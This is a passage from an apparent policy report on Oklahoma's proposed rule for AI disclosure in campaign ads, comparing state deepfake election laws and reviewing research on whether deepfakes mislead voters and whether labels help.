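- "Synthetic media was used in creating portions of this communication."

Viewers would not learn from any of them that Mazzei never hugged Clinton. June's alternative, that the content "did not actually occur", would make that clear, but it would be misleading on an ad like the Texas one in which an AI double of James Talarico recited posts the real Talarico had written.

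The options in June also included directing viewers to the unedited version of any real media that a campaign had altered. This would have suited the McCall ad, since viewers could have watched his original commercial. It would not help with the Clinton hug if AI generated the scene from scratch. Another option was to record in the file's metadata which tool made the deepfake and when. Commissioner Howard Johnson added that a rule should specify the text's size, how long it stays on screen and how fast an announcer may read it.

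Parody is harder to settle. In August the staff asked whether to exempt obvious parody, memes, news reports, clips of candidate debates and content made by volunteers. If obvious parody were exempt, the "Banana Chuck" ad might not need a label, because no one would think McCall had posed with the banana. Viewers might still believe the accusation behind the joke, as with the "Fraudy Loops" ad in California, but an AI label would not correct that belief.

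The last choice is whom to cover. Oklahoma's constitution gives the commission authority over campaigns for state office and ballot measures, and over the conduct of state officers and employees. The commission can't write rules for the state's congressional races. Separate statutes govern county, city and school campaigns, so those statutes would determine how far an AI rule applied to a school board race.

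Even in state races, the current "paid for by" rules might cover too few ads to be a good base for AI labels. The Oklahoma Ethics Commission's April slides, *Commission Meeting* (2026), list two kinds of outside advertising the rules cover. An independent expenditure pays for a message that expressly urges people to vote for or against a candidate. An "electioneering communication" only mentions a candidate for state office, but it counts if it runs within 30 days of a primary or runoff, or 60 days of a general election, and targets enough people (25,000 for a statewide race, 2,500 for a state House district).

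Suppose a group mails 2,000 voters in a state representative's district an AI-generated picture of the representative accepting a bag of cash. If the mailer doesn't tell them how to vote, it falls into neither category, even if the group sends it the day before the election. A mailer about an officeholder who isn't running, as in two of the four cases that first drew the commission's attention, also falls into neither. An AI rule that copied these categories would therefore not cover some of the mailers that prompted it. It probably also wouldn't cover fakes that supporters post for free, because the existing rules depend on someone spending money.

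### How a rule takes effect

News reports have described lawmakers as having to approve the commission's rules. Article XXIX, section 3 of the Oklahoma Constitution is more favorable to the commission, because a rule takes effect unless lawmakers act to stop it. The steps are:

1. The commission publishes a draft, which it has promised to do at least five days before the hearing, and takes public comments.
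2. After the hearing, the commissioners vote on whether to adopt the rule.
3. The commission presents the adopted rule to both houses of the legislature and the governor on the second day of the annual session, which in 2027 is February 2.
4. The legislature may disapprove the rule during that session by passing a joint resolution through both houses. The governor may veto the resolution, and lawmakers would then need a two-thirds vote in each house to override the veto.
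5. If they don't disapprove it, the rule takes effect. The Oklahoma Ethics Commission's *Rule Amendments* page gives May 27, 2021, the day the legislature adjourned, as the effective date of that year's changes.

SB 746 and HB 3299 died because the legislature did not pass them, but inaction would help an AI rule, which would survive if either house declined to vote on a resolution against it. Stitt leaves office in January, so his successor would decide whether to veto any such resolution.

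The commission must adopt the rule before February 2 or wait for the 2028 session. If it meets that deadline and the legislature doesn't object, the rule should be in force by the end of May 2027, well before the 2028 legislative primaries.

The commission can also reconsider a rule after adopting it. In May 2026 it considered withdrawing two new lobbying rules that it had already sent to the legislature, according to the Oklahoma Ethics Commission's *Regular Commission Meeting* (2026) slides. Opponents of an AI rule could therefore try to persuade the commissioners to withdraw it before it takes effect.

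Bruce Boone said in June that parts of the problem were outside the commission's jurisdiction and needed state law, and that the commission would probably work "in tandem" with legislators. She did not publicly specify which parts, but the commission's powers suggest an answer. The commission can attach civil penalties to its own rules, but a new crime like the one in HB 3299 would need a statute. A right for candidates to sue, like the one in SB 746, would most likely need one too. A statute could also cover people who make fakes without spending campaign money.

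### Support for labels, and the doubts

The staff argue that a disclosure label lets an ad run while giving voters information they can use to judge it. Oklahoma campaigns must already name the sponsor on their ads, so a line about AI would fit a system they know. Bruce Boone also told KGOU that the commission did not want to decide which statements campaigns may make.

Her staff warned in June that federal judges had objected to vague definitions, speculative claims of harm to a candidate, burdens on satire and laws that let too many people sue. Labels avoid some of these problems, but the staff noted that the California and Hawaii rulings had also dealt with compelled speech, words the government forces a speaker to include. The August slides cited Washington state's disclosure law for synthetic media, which had not faced a constitutional challenge, but that is weaker support than a court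 decision upholding the law. The slides also cited Washington's victory against Meta, but that case was about who pays for political ads, not AI.

The staff's comparisons with other states also contained mistakes. In June they counted 36 states with deepfake laws, although their own breakdown added up to 30. By August they had changed the total to 31. They also listed state election officials as the enforcers of Utah's law, which leaves enforcement to private lawsuits. Commissioners who chose Utah as a model might expect more official enforcement than Utah has.

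Some legislators want a ban as well as disclosure rules. Rep. Jim Olsen, the Republican who chairs the House Elections and Ethics Committee, told the Tulsa Flyer that he would start with disclosure and "eventually have both." He acknowledged that courts might reject a ban, but thought legislators should do their job and let the courts do theirs.

Sen. Julia Kirt, the Senate's Democratic leader, was more worried about enforcement. Her caucus generally supports stronger rules, but she feared that the state would adopt them without giving the commission the capacity to investigate violations. The commission may also need that capacity for other work in 2027. At the December 3 meeting, Weintraub proposed a code of conduct for elected officials, which could extend the commission's enforcement beyond campaign finance (Ramos, 2026, *Oklahoma ethics commission considers new code of conduct for public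 officials*).

Bruce Boone said in August that one commissioner might want a stricter rule and another a more lenient one, and added, "We may not get agreement."

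## How do the laws of the 31 states differ?

In June 2026 the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) counted 31 states with election deepfake laws. Twenty-eight required disclosure, and Oklahoma will join this group if it adopts a labeling rule. The other three, Maryland, Minnesota and Texas, prohibited some deepfakes even with a label. Stefani Langehennig, an AI policy scholar at the University of Denver, wrote in an article republished by the Kansas Press Association that most of the 31 acted in 2024 or later. Disclosure laws differ on who must comply, when, and what happens to those who don't, so the protection they give candidates can vary greatly from state to state.

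### Why the counts differ

NCSL still counted about 31 states in early October, according to *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (Walker, 2026). That count includes California and Hawaii, where courts had permanently blocked deepfake laws, so *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (Axios, 2026) put the number of states with laws in effect at 29. The lower figure leaves out California, even though its 2019 law and its labeling rule for political committees stayed in force. California also passed AB 502 in September, which arguably makes it the fourth state with a ban.

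Public Citizen's *Tracker*, last updated on October 21, lists enacted laws in 33 states. A court struck down Hawaii's law, and a temporary law in Massachusetts expired in February 2025, which leaves 31 states. Pluribus News' *Midterms put deepfake election laws to test* attributed the same total to Public Citizen in July. NCSL also counted 31 but included Hawaii, so it apparently left out at least one state that Public Citizen counts.

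Some totals are older, such as the 28 states in Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States*, which is current to January 9, 2026, before Maine, Tennessee, Vermont, Maryland and Louisiana passed their laws. Others use a broader definition. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley Rein, includes laws that give people a property-like right in their own face and voice, and names Virginia as an example. Public Citizen lists no enacted law for Virginia and marks two election deepfake bills from 2025 as vetoed.

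Sources also disagree about which laws are bans. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* lists Oregon among the states that prohibit deepfakes even with a disclaimer. But Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* (2026) describes the law as requiring candidates to disclose their use of AI, which fits NCSL's count.

### The parts of a statute

The 31 states' laws have similar parts, but the details vary widely. Legislators had personal reasons to act, since a fake speech could damage their reputations and chances of reelection. But according to Tech Policy Press' *To Craft Effective State Laws on Deepfakes and Elections, Mind the Details*, they focused mostly on the harm that false information does to the public.

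The laws differ first in who must comply. Oregon's law applies to candidates, Utah's to people who make or pay for ads with campaign money, and Maryland's to anyone who creates, uses or spreads a deepfake. Of these, only Maryland's would cover a supporter who makes a deepfake without being asked and posts it for free.

Each state's definition of a deepfake determines which media its law covers. In a comparison for NCSL, *The Federal and State Legislative Landscape on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Hooshidary and Kuckuk (2024) found that Wisconsin's law covered audio and video, Washington's also covered still images, and Texas's covered only video. Michigan's law applies only to media generated by AI. Minnesota's applies to any fake that depends substantially on "technical means" rather than a person's skill at impersonation. A fake made in Photoshop without AI could therefore violate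 Minnesota's law but not Michigan's, and a human impressionist would violate neither.

Definitions can also become dated. Idaho and Washington name "generative adversarial network techniques", which are only one way for AI to produce images. Both states add "or other digital technology", which should cover content from other kinds of models, though Hooshidary and Kuckuk worried that such definitions might miss it.

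In many states, liability also depends on what the distributor knew or intended. MultiState found that some states require an intent to deceive, while others penalize people who should have known that the content was fake. The difference matters most to people who share other people's videos. A supporter who carelessly forwards a fake might be liable under a "should have known" standard, but not where the law requires an intent to deceive.

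The most common pre-election window is 90 days. Colorado's begins 60 days before a primary and 90 days before a general election. Washington and Maryland have no window. Some states prescribe the label's exact words and type size, while others require only a clear statement. Colorado also requires the file's metadata to identify the AI tool and when it made the deepfake.

Most laws exempt satire, news organizations and online platforms, but the exemptions differ. Maryland exempts satire and parody outright. A Maryland broadcaster may air a deepfake if federal law requires the station to carry the candidate's ad, or if a news program clearly warns the audience. The station may also air a paid deepfake if it made a good-faith effort to establish that the ad isn't deceptive. Louisiana exempts only media companies that had no say in the ad. It doesn't exempt satire, but its law covers only ads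 that a reasonable observer would take for an authentic record.

Finally, the laws differ in the remedies they offer. In most states, a candidate shown in an ad can ask a court to stop it. Mississippi also lets other people sue if a deepfake falsely depicts them. Alabama lets defendants recover their legal costs from anyone who sues frivolously, which gives some protection to a campaign whose opponent claims that a genuine recording is fake.

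About a third of the states with these laws had criminal penalties in 2024, according to Hooshidary and Kuckuk. The fines vary widely. Michigan's is $500 for a first violation, while Colorado's civil penalty can include 10 percent of what the sponsor spent promoting the deepfake. For the average unlabeled AI ad in the Wesleyan Media Project's September count, 10 percent would be about $55,000, or 55 times Utah's maximum for one violation.

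| State | Does a label make the deepfake legal? | When the law applies | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | No | 30 days before an election | Up to one year in jail |
| Minnesota | No | 90 days before an election | Prison or a fine, which can reach $10,000 for a second violation |
| Maryland | No | All year | Up to five years in prison, a $5,000 fine or both |
| Louisiana | Yes | All year, but only for ads that seek votes | Up to two years in prison, a $2,000 fine or both |
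| Colorado | Yes | 60 days before a primary, 90 before a general election | Can include 10% of the money spent promoting the deepfake |
| Utah | Yes | All year | Civil penalty of up to $1,000 |

### A fake confession in Louisiana, Maryland and Texas

Langehennig uses the example of a fake video in which a candidate admits to taking a bribe. Suppose a state senate campaign uses AI to make such a video of its opponent, adds a line urging people to vote against him, and runs it online two weeks before the election. The campaign knows the confession is false, and the video looks real.

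In Louisiana, the campaign may run the video if it discloses the use of AI. The governor vetoed two deepfake bills in 2024 over free speech concerns but signed this disclosure rule in June 2026, and it took effect on August 1. Under the Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 459* (2026), leaving out the disclosure is a crime if the campaign intended to injure the candidate's reputation or deceive voters. The maximum penalty is a $2,000 fine, two years in prison or both. Local district attorneys generally decide whether to prosecute.

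The law may not cover videos that AI generates from scratch. An ad needs a label only if it falsely looks like an authentic record of the candidate's speech or conduct and also appears to "replace an individual's likeness" with the candidate's. That describes a face swap, in which AI puts the candidate's face on an actor's body. A video made from scratch doesn't replace anyone's likeness, so the campaign could argue that its confession needs no label. A court might reject that argument, because the legislature declared that it wanted to stop AI images and voices of candidates from deceiving the public. But defendants in criminal cases can usually insist on the law's exact wording.

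Louisiana's law also leaves out candidates for federal office, whom federal law may prevent states from covering. If the victim were running for Congress, the fake confession would need no label. Axios' *Political campaigns will need to disclose deepfakes* (2026) describes an AI video from the state's Republican U.S. Senate primary that showed Rep. Julia Letlow referring to her late husband. The law would not have covered that video even if it had been in force at the time.

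A separate Louisiana law on campaign phone calls appears to protect more people. Any campaign call that uses AI to mimic a public figure must start with a disclosure, and Phelps Dunbar's *Louisiana Targets AI Use in Political Communications and Digital Content* (2026) notes that public figures include elected federal officials. So a campaign might have to disclose that it cloned a congressman's voice for a phone call, but not that it faked a video of him. Fines reach $2,500 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones.

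Maryland has no exemption for labeled deepfakes. SB 141, which took effect on June 1, 2026, defines a deepfake as a realistic but false depiction that an ordinary person would take for real. The Maryland General Assembly's *Election Law* (2026) prohibits knowingly or recklessly using one to produce materially false information in order to influence votes. The fake confession fits that description. A very prominent label might still help the campaign's defense, since an ordinary person who read it might not take the video for real.

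But Maryland prosecutors must also prove that the deepfake harmed "a voter, potential voter, or petition", or that the campaign intended it to. The law doesn't define harm, and the list doesn't include candidates. A prosecutor could argue that deceiving people about a bribe harms them as voters, but Langehennig cautions that misleading them about a candidate does not automatically violate the law. A conviction could bring a $5,000 fine, five years in prison or both.

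The Maryland candidate could not sue under SB 141, because only the state can enforce it. Election officials could not have the video removed either, because they may ask a court to order the removal only of false information about voting procedures, election results or voting rights, and the video is about a candidate's supposed bribe.

In Texas the campaign would probably be committing a crime under the statute reprinted in TCPAWorld's *TEXAS DID IT FIRST* (2024). The campaign ran its video within the law's 30-day window and meant both to deceive voters and to hurt its opponent. The video must also show a real person "performing an action that did not occur in reality", and confessing on camera presumably counts. The law has no exception for labeled videos, but a label would help the campaign argue that it didn't intend to deceive anyone. The maximum jail term is one year.

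The Texas offense requires a person both to create the video and to have it published, so supporters who only repost the confession would not commit it. In 2025 a bill to remove the 30-day limit, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 401*, failed. A bill to require AI labels passed the Texas House that year but stalled in the Senate, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Texas election law therefore allows the fake confession without a label until 30 days before the election.

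Minnesota's ban would fit the case better. According to WashU Law's *Political Media*, it covers unauthorized deepfakes of candidates circulated to injure the candidate or influence the election, with or without disclosure. It applies for 90 days and includes audio and still images. Prosecutors would not have to prove harm to a voter, as they would in Maryland. Opponents have challenged the law in court.

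### How the laws worked in 2026

Maryland officials had received five complaints under the new law by early November and found one violation, according to WCBM's *SUN* (2026), a republished Baltimore Sun report. The violation was an ad that gave voters the wrong date for Election Day.

Two complaints about AI or a politician's likeness had no public outcome. One was about an AI-generated photo that Ed Hale, a Republican candidate for governor, posted of his primary opponent, Dan Cox, embracing Gov. Wes Moore. In the other, Moore's lawyers objected to an ad that they said used his likeness to falsely suggest he opposed a redistricting measure. The elections board did not answer questions about the status of either complaint. The state prosecutor, who receives complaints outside the board's authority, declined to comment on investigations.

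Candace Turitto, who directs the Applied Political Analytics Program at the University of Maryland, told the Sun that some campaigns might consider a misleading ad worth a $5,000 fine, especially if legal action came after the election. The possible prison term is a stronger deterrent, but only if candidates think prosecutors will seek it.

In Texas, Vikki Goodwin, the Democratic candidate for lieutenant governor, filed a police complaint against the Republican incumbent, Dan Patrick, over his campaign's AI attack ads. *Vikki Goodwin files police complaint on Dan Patrick ads* (Leggio, 2026) reported the complaint on September 21, 43 days before the election. The ads showed a fake Goodwin at a football game in a shirt with the word "taxes" instead of "Texas". Patrick's spokesperson dismissed the video as "obvious parody", but the campaign eventually took the ads down.

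On the ordinary reading of the Texas law, its 30-day window did not open until October 4. Walker reported that Goodwin argued for counting the 30 days back from the start of early voting. Her reading makes practical sense, because a fake can mislead early voters before a window tied to Election Day has been open for long. But the statute mentions only "an election", and courts tend to read criminal laws narrowly. The ads disappeared without a prosecution, although it isn't clear that Goodwin's complaint was the reason.

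Other candidates went to court themselves. In Arizona, Joseph Chaplik, a Republican running for Congress, sued a political action committee for defamation and accused it of violating the state's law on AI images, according to *Joseph Chaplik sues for defamation over dark-money PAC's attack ads* (Fischer, 2026). In Colorado, an ad with a deepfake of state Sen. Cathy Kipp led to a case in October that was expected to set a precedent, according to CBS News' *Deepfake ad of Colorado state senator prompts first-of-its-kind court case* (2026). When Jackson reported on Michigan's law for NPR, it had led to one lawsuit, filed by a state senate candidate who objected to a false portrayal.

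Some candidates sent only a lawyer's letter. In Wisconsin, Rep. Derrick Van Orden, a Republican, posted an AI-generated video of his Democratic opponent, Rebecca Cooke, saying she wanted to "take advantage of as much corruption as possible". Her lawyers told him to stop. He replied with an AI-generated duck yelling "cease and desist", according to Walker. A Democratic challenger in North Carolina sent a similar letter to a state senator, but the state had no law on AI campaign ads to support it.

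By early December, none of these disputes was known to have led to a criminal conviction. A law can still deter people without producing cases. Rep. Matthew Bierlein, a Republican who cosponsored Michigan's law, credits it with keeping AI ads there mostly to over-the-top satire, such as a candidate for governor chasing Democrats with a tractor. He told Jackson that the makers could easily have produced realistic and damaging fakes instead. But Oklahoma had no law and still got the cartoonish "Banana Chuck" ad along with its fake Clinton hug, so the style of Michigan's ads is weak evidence of deterrence.

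### Whether the tool should matter

An AI ad showed John Fleming, who lost Louisiana's Republican Senate primary to Letlow, driving a bus full of immigrants. He told Axios that the ad "ran constantly" but said he doesn't blame AI: "You can say dishonest things whether they're AI or not."

Powers Gardner and Cleland turn a similar point into a general rule, arguing that the use of AI should not change whether conduct is legal. Their practical reason is that legislators can't define AI well. A narrow definition lets a dishonest campaign produce the same lie with another tool, while a broad one may cover photo editing or even autocomplete.

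They want legislators to ban specific kinds of deception, including lies about when and where to vote, impersonation of candidates and fabricated endorsements. The bans would cover only people who knew the content was false and intended to deceive voters or keep them from voting. The rules would apply shortly before an election and focus on campaigns, committees and paid consultants rather than everyone who shares a clip. A robocall with the wrong election date would be illegal whether the caller used a cloned voice or a hired actor.

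In a possible case of a fabricated endorsement in Arizona, Democratic state representative Lorena Austin said that images linking her to a group of Democrats supporting the Republican candidate for governor were deepfakes (Rummel and Barchenger, 2026, *Arizona Democratic lawmaker*). Pasting her into a real photograph by hand would have given voters the same false message.

Focusing on conduct would also draw attention to fakes that don't show candidates. Los Angeles County's registrar reported that someone had used AI to alter public footage of ballot counting in the June primary to support claims of fraud. Louisiana's ad law would not apply to such a video because it covers only fake depictions of candidates and certain elected officials.

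The three states that NCSL counts as having bans already come close to this approach. Texas's definition doesn't mention a tool, and Maryland's and Minnesota's cover digital or technical methods besides AI. Louisiana, Michigan and Utah, however, require labels only for AI content.

Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs the Center on Technology Policy at New York University, also favors technology-neutral rules. He doubts that AI-specific laws make much difference, partly because political ads usually don't change voters' minds about candidates. But he told Jackson that AI content differs from older satire in the scale and speed of its production, and perhaps in its realism.

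Public Citizen, which helped write several of the state laws, stresses the danger of a convincing fake that appears days or hours before an election, when there is no time to debunk it. Ilana Beller, who works on the issue for the group, also worries that politicians caught in real wrongdoing will dismiss genuine recordings as AI fakes. The risk of a late fake is a good reason for fast remedies but a weaker reason to limit a law to AI, since a campaign could release a doctored photograph just as late. The difference with AI is that more people can produce a convincing fake quickly.

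A better argument for new laws is that existing ones may not cover AI-generated content. In January 2024, a political consultant sent New Hampshire voters robocalls in an AI clone of President Joe Biden's voice. The state charged him under existing laws with 13 counts of voter suppression and 13 of impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him on every count in June 2025. His lawyers had argued that the national party had not approved the primary and that Biden was not a declared candidate on the ballot. By the time of the verdict, New Hampshire had passed a law requiring political ads to disclose deceptive AI.

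Powers Gardner and Cleland instead conclude from the case that legislators should close such gaps for everyone who commits the deception, whatever tool they use. Existing rules still allowed the Federal Communications Commission to fine the consultant $6 million for faking the caller ID.

AI-specific rules are easiest to defend when they require only a label. Officials can then check whether a campaign used AI without deciding whether its message is true, a judgment that Oklahoma's Ethics Commission wants to avoid. Powers Gardner and Cleland would apply the same transparency rules to human-made ads, but officials would then need another way to decide which ads require a label, most obviously by judging whether they are deceptive. Bans already depend on that judgment, so limiting them to AI has little benefit. A fake confession that is harmful enough to justify prison is just as harmful when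 the campaign hires a lookalike instead of using AI.

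## Do fake campaign ads mislead voters, and do AI labels help?

Most people cannot recognize a well-made deepfake, and in experiments a fake scandal lowers their opinion of the politician it shows. The effect on votes is less certain, because the experiments only record how people say they would vote. Labels reduce belief in fakes but don't remove all of their influence. Many viewers overlook the labels, and those who notice them may start to doubt true content.

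### Can people spot a deepfake?

Brandon Amacher, a critic of an outright ban in Utah, led a study of this question at Utah Valley University, *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security* (Amacher, Banner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers surveyed 632 people online, a politically representative sample of the US population. Each person first said how they would vote on an invented ballot measure about federal housing assistance, then watched one of four videos, chosen at random: a real video for the measure, a real video against it, and a deepfake of each. Students had made the deepfakes with publicly available tools. Participants then answered the ballot question again and rated the speaker before the researchers told them that the video might be fake.

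Of those who watched a deepfake, 16.4 percent identified it as one, 58.7 percent thought it was real, and the remaining quarter were unsure. KUER's *Think you can spot a deepfake?* (2026) reported that only 16 percent could tell a real video from an imitation, which is slightly inaccurate because nobody saw both kinds.

Across all the videos, real and fake, 19.3 percent of participants guessed "deepfake". If about half saw a real video, roughly 22 percent of that half wrongly called it fake, so people were no more likely to suspect the deepfakes than the real videos. Democrats, Republicans and independents did about equally badly.

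Feeling well informed didn't help either. People who called themselves "extremely familiar" with deepfakes judged their video correctly 40.5 percent of the time, compared with 41.9 percent for those "not at all familiar." (These rates are higher because they include real videos, for which the most common guess was right.) But Amacher's team only asked people how familiar they felt and didn't test their knowledge or train them to spot fakes, so the result doesn't show that teaching AI literacy is useless. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reviews earlier experiments with such lessons and reports mixed results. Some lessons made people less willing to share misinformation or less influenced by it. Others didn't help people spot fakes and made them distrust real videos too.

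In an election, viewers have clues that the Utah participants lacked, such as the name of the account that posted a video or a news report debunking it. The Utah result applies best to realistic ads like Rep. Mike Collins's fake video of Sen. Jon Ossoff, not to obvious parody.

### Do deepfakes change opinions?

Amacher and his team also reported that deepfakes changed opinions as much as real videos did, but their evidence for this is weaker. They measured how far each person's answer moved but ignored the direction, so someone who turned against the measure after watching a video in favor of it counted the same as someone the video persuaded. No group answered twice without watching a video, so some answers may have changed anyway. They found no statistically significant difference between real and fake videos, but with 632 people divided among four videos, they could have missed a modest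 one.

The videos also didn't show a candidate. The closest campaign equivalent is the AI-generated nurse who warns that a ballot measure will close her hospital. Her argument may be no better or worse coming from a real nurse. A fake confession is different because it gives voters false evidence about a person.

Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, tested that kind of fake on 2,085 people. Videos suggesting a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice damaged the reputation of an innocent politician and changed how people said they would vote. Fakes made with conventional editing did as much harm as deepfakes, which supports the case for rules that apply regardless of the tool used. Text-only fakes did no substantial damage.

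Other researchers found less difference between video and text. An Irish experiment with 443 people used deepfakes of Irish politicians made by a student with no special training. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* reported that the deepfakes made people less willing to vote for the politicians shown, but did not consistently do so more than the same kind of story in text. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025) likewise found that people believed fake videos about as readily as fake text or audio. Much of the harm may therefore come from the accusation itself, and a law on AI video would not stop campaigns from making the same false accusation in writing.

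Voters can also think less of a politician because of a video they don't believe. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment led by Michael Hameleers of the University of Amsterdam with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. The American deepfake showed Rep. Nancy Pelosi, a Democrat, apparently sympathizing with the rioters who stormed the Capitol. Viewers found it far less believable than a genuine speech, yet their opinion of her fell. The drop was largest among people who had liked her, and it had mostly faded by the end of the week.

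Fact-checks made Hameleers's participants even less likely to believe the videos but didn't repair the politicians' reputations. In Dan's experiment, a fact-check greatly reduced or even eliminated the damage. The results may differ because most of Hameleers's participants already doubted the videos and so learned little from a correction. If so, fact-checks may work best on the plausible fakes that worry legislators most.

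### What does a label change?

Clark and Lewandowsky tested a video similar to the fake bribe confession used above to compare state laws. In it, a fictional local official named John Carter, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, admits taking a bribe. One version showed an actor, and a deepfake version showed another man's face. In a third version, slot machine noise drowned out the incriminating words. The researchers asked 275 Americans whether Carter was guilty, on a scale from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes).

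| Video | No warning | Warning that deepfakes exist | Warning that this video is a deepfake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake confession | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Real confession | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |
| Confession drowned out | −0.29 | not tested | not tested |

Without a warning, the fake was as convincing as the real video. Telling people outright that it was a deepfake removed about 60 percent of its effect, measured against the version in which they couldn't hear the confession. The rest remained, even among people who believed the warning.

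The groups were small, with 34 to 48 people each. Carter is fictional, so participants knew almost nothing about him apart from the video, and the researchers accept that this may partly explain why it still influenced them. Voters who have followed a real senator for years have more information to judge by. But a larger British experiment had a similar result. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) showed about 1,000 people a deepfake witness accusing a fictional politician of a hit-and-run. A warning reduced the video's effect, but warned viewers still thought the politician guiltier than people who never saw the video did.

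In both experiments the warning came before the video and was hard to miss, but labels online are usually less prominent. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that tested a small banner below an image with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with a misleading AI-generated image that had circulated online. The post had either no label or one of several that described how the image was made, warned that it could mislead, or did both.

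Every label reduced belief in the post's claim. In the second experiment the average drop was a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to move a typical viewer from the middle of the unlabeled group to about its 40th percentile. The wording mattered:

- In the first experiment, a label saying only that AI had generated the image reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations. One saying that the media was "altered, manipulated, or fabricated" reduced it by 0.27.
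- In the second, a label that mentioned AI and also warned that the image could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34.

The plain AI label barely affected people's willingness to share the post, with drops of 0.04 and 0.07 that could easily be due to chance. The other labels in the first experiment did make people less willing to share. *Labeling Synthetic Content* (2025) found that labels convinced users that content came from AI without changing how much they liked, commented on or shared it. This limits how useful labels are for videos like the ones about Pratt, which became famous through sharing.

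Wittenberg and her colleagues asked people what they would do and did not observe their actual behavior. They used still images and ran the study when fewer people knew what AI could produce. Some participants said they had at first missed the banner.

### Labels on true content

Because all the images in those two experiments were misleading, it was always an improvement when people believed them less. But a label can also make people doubt accurate information. Wittenberg and colleagues cite earlier research in which people rated headlines labeled as AI-generated as less accurate, even when they were true, because they assumed AI had made up the whole story.

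*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found the same problem in experiments with 11,044 people. Labeling an image in a political news post as AI-generated made people less likely to believe or share the post, even when its claim was true. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025), which surveyed 3,861 people, also found that an AI label made a news article about a proposed policy seem less accurate, but had few other effects.

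Utah's law creates a risk that voters will doubt accurate campaign ads. Suppose a candidate's video ad gives correct figures for school spending in front of an AI-drawn sunrise. The law requires a label because of the sunrise, but voters may take the label as a reason to doubt the figures.

Labels seem to matter less when AI only writes an argument. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans written messages about policy. Most people believed the label, but it didn't make the messages less persuasive. That is reasonable, because an argument doesn't get worse if a machine wrote it, while a picture of an event loses its value as evidence if the event never happened. If the same holds for video, a label would reduce the effect of a fake confession more than that of the AI nurse.

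### What do labels do in campaign ads?

In 2024, Scott Babwah Brennen's team at New York University showed people political ads for invented county commission candidates, with Michigan's AI label, Florida's AI label or no label. Brennen said in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024) that many viewers didn't notice the labels and that the effects were small. Where the labels had an effect, they hurt the candidate who used AI.

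This was clearest in attack ads. Viewers rated the attacker and the target about equally when the ad had no label. Adding one lowered their opinion of the attacker but didn't change their opinion of the target. So a label may give campaigns a reason to avoid AI attack ads, but this experiment showed no sign that it helps the target.

Labels lowered viewers' ratings of candidates from their own party or with no stated party, but not of candidates from the other party, whom they already rated poorly. Labels could therefore hurt campaigns more than their small average effect suggests, because campaigns also use ads to raise money and get their own supporters to vote.

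Michigan's label says the video "depicts speech or conduct that did not occur" but doesn't mention AI, and viewers tended to assume someone had used ordinary video editing. Florida's label mentions generative AI but doesn't say whether anything in the ad is false.

The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants tested a mock ad in which a candidate for mayor promotes himself and criticizes his opponent. It compared a version made without AI to one in which AI generated the candidate's voice and facial expressions. Some viewers of each version saw the words "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence." According to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*, approval of the message fell sharply as soon as the disclaimer appeared, even on the ad made without AI. Many viewers missed the disclaimer when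 it was in small type, but large type reduced trust more.

Consultants have an interest in showing that labels are harmful, and the trade magazine gives no sample size. But the finding that people overlook small labels matches Brennen's. It also fits *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025), a British experiment on news photos in which readers poorly remembered where a photo came from.

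FiftyPlusOne drew a bolder conclusion from the AAPC study, suggesting that an AI ad about James Talarico could make voters more skeptical of its accusation. The study can't show that, because the AI version of its mock ad didn't invent anything about the opponent. Brennen's experiment is a closer comparison, and in it a label didn't change the target's ratings.

### Do deepfakes change votes?

Research on ordinary ads supports Brennen's view that they rarely change which candidate people choose. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) cites 59 randomized experiments that found small effects regardless of an ad's context, message, sender or audience. But a video of a candidate confessing to a crime makes a more serious accusation than most ads do, so those results may understate the effect of a convincing fake.

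Small effects can also decide close races. Suppose a state House candidate is about to win by 5,050 votes to 4,950, and 5,000 of those voters see a fake confession. If 50 of them, or one in a hundred, switch from her to her opponent, the race is tied. The same effect wouldn't change the result if she were winning by ten points.

Timing could matter as much as the size of the effect. In Hameleers's experiment, most of the damage faded within a week, so a fake that voters see once in September may have little effect by November. Public Citizen's worry about last-minute fakes is more plausible for the same reason, because opinions would have no time to recover before the vote. Campaigns can also repeat an ad for weeks, and American participants who saw the Pelosi deepfake twice thought even less of her.

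There is little evidence from actual elections. *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections* (Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta, 2025) concluded that AI did not have the catastrophic effect on the 2024 US election that many people had predicted, but that the data were too poor for firm conclusions. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) found that most deepfakes in that campaign reached only small audiences. Realistic fabrications were rare but drew more engagement than most other political fakes. Both elections had far fewer paid AI ads than the 2026 midterms, so they are a weak guide to the effects of those ads.

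Candidates' accounts don't settle the question either. A candidate for mayor in Louisiana partly blamed a deepfake ad for his defeat. Amacher and his colleagues point out that the targets of deepfakes often say the fakes swung the election, while the people who benefit play down their effect.

### The cost to real recordings

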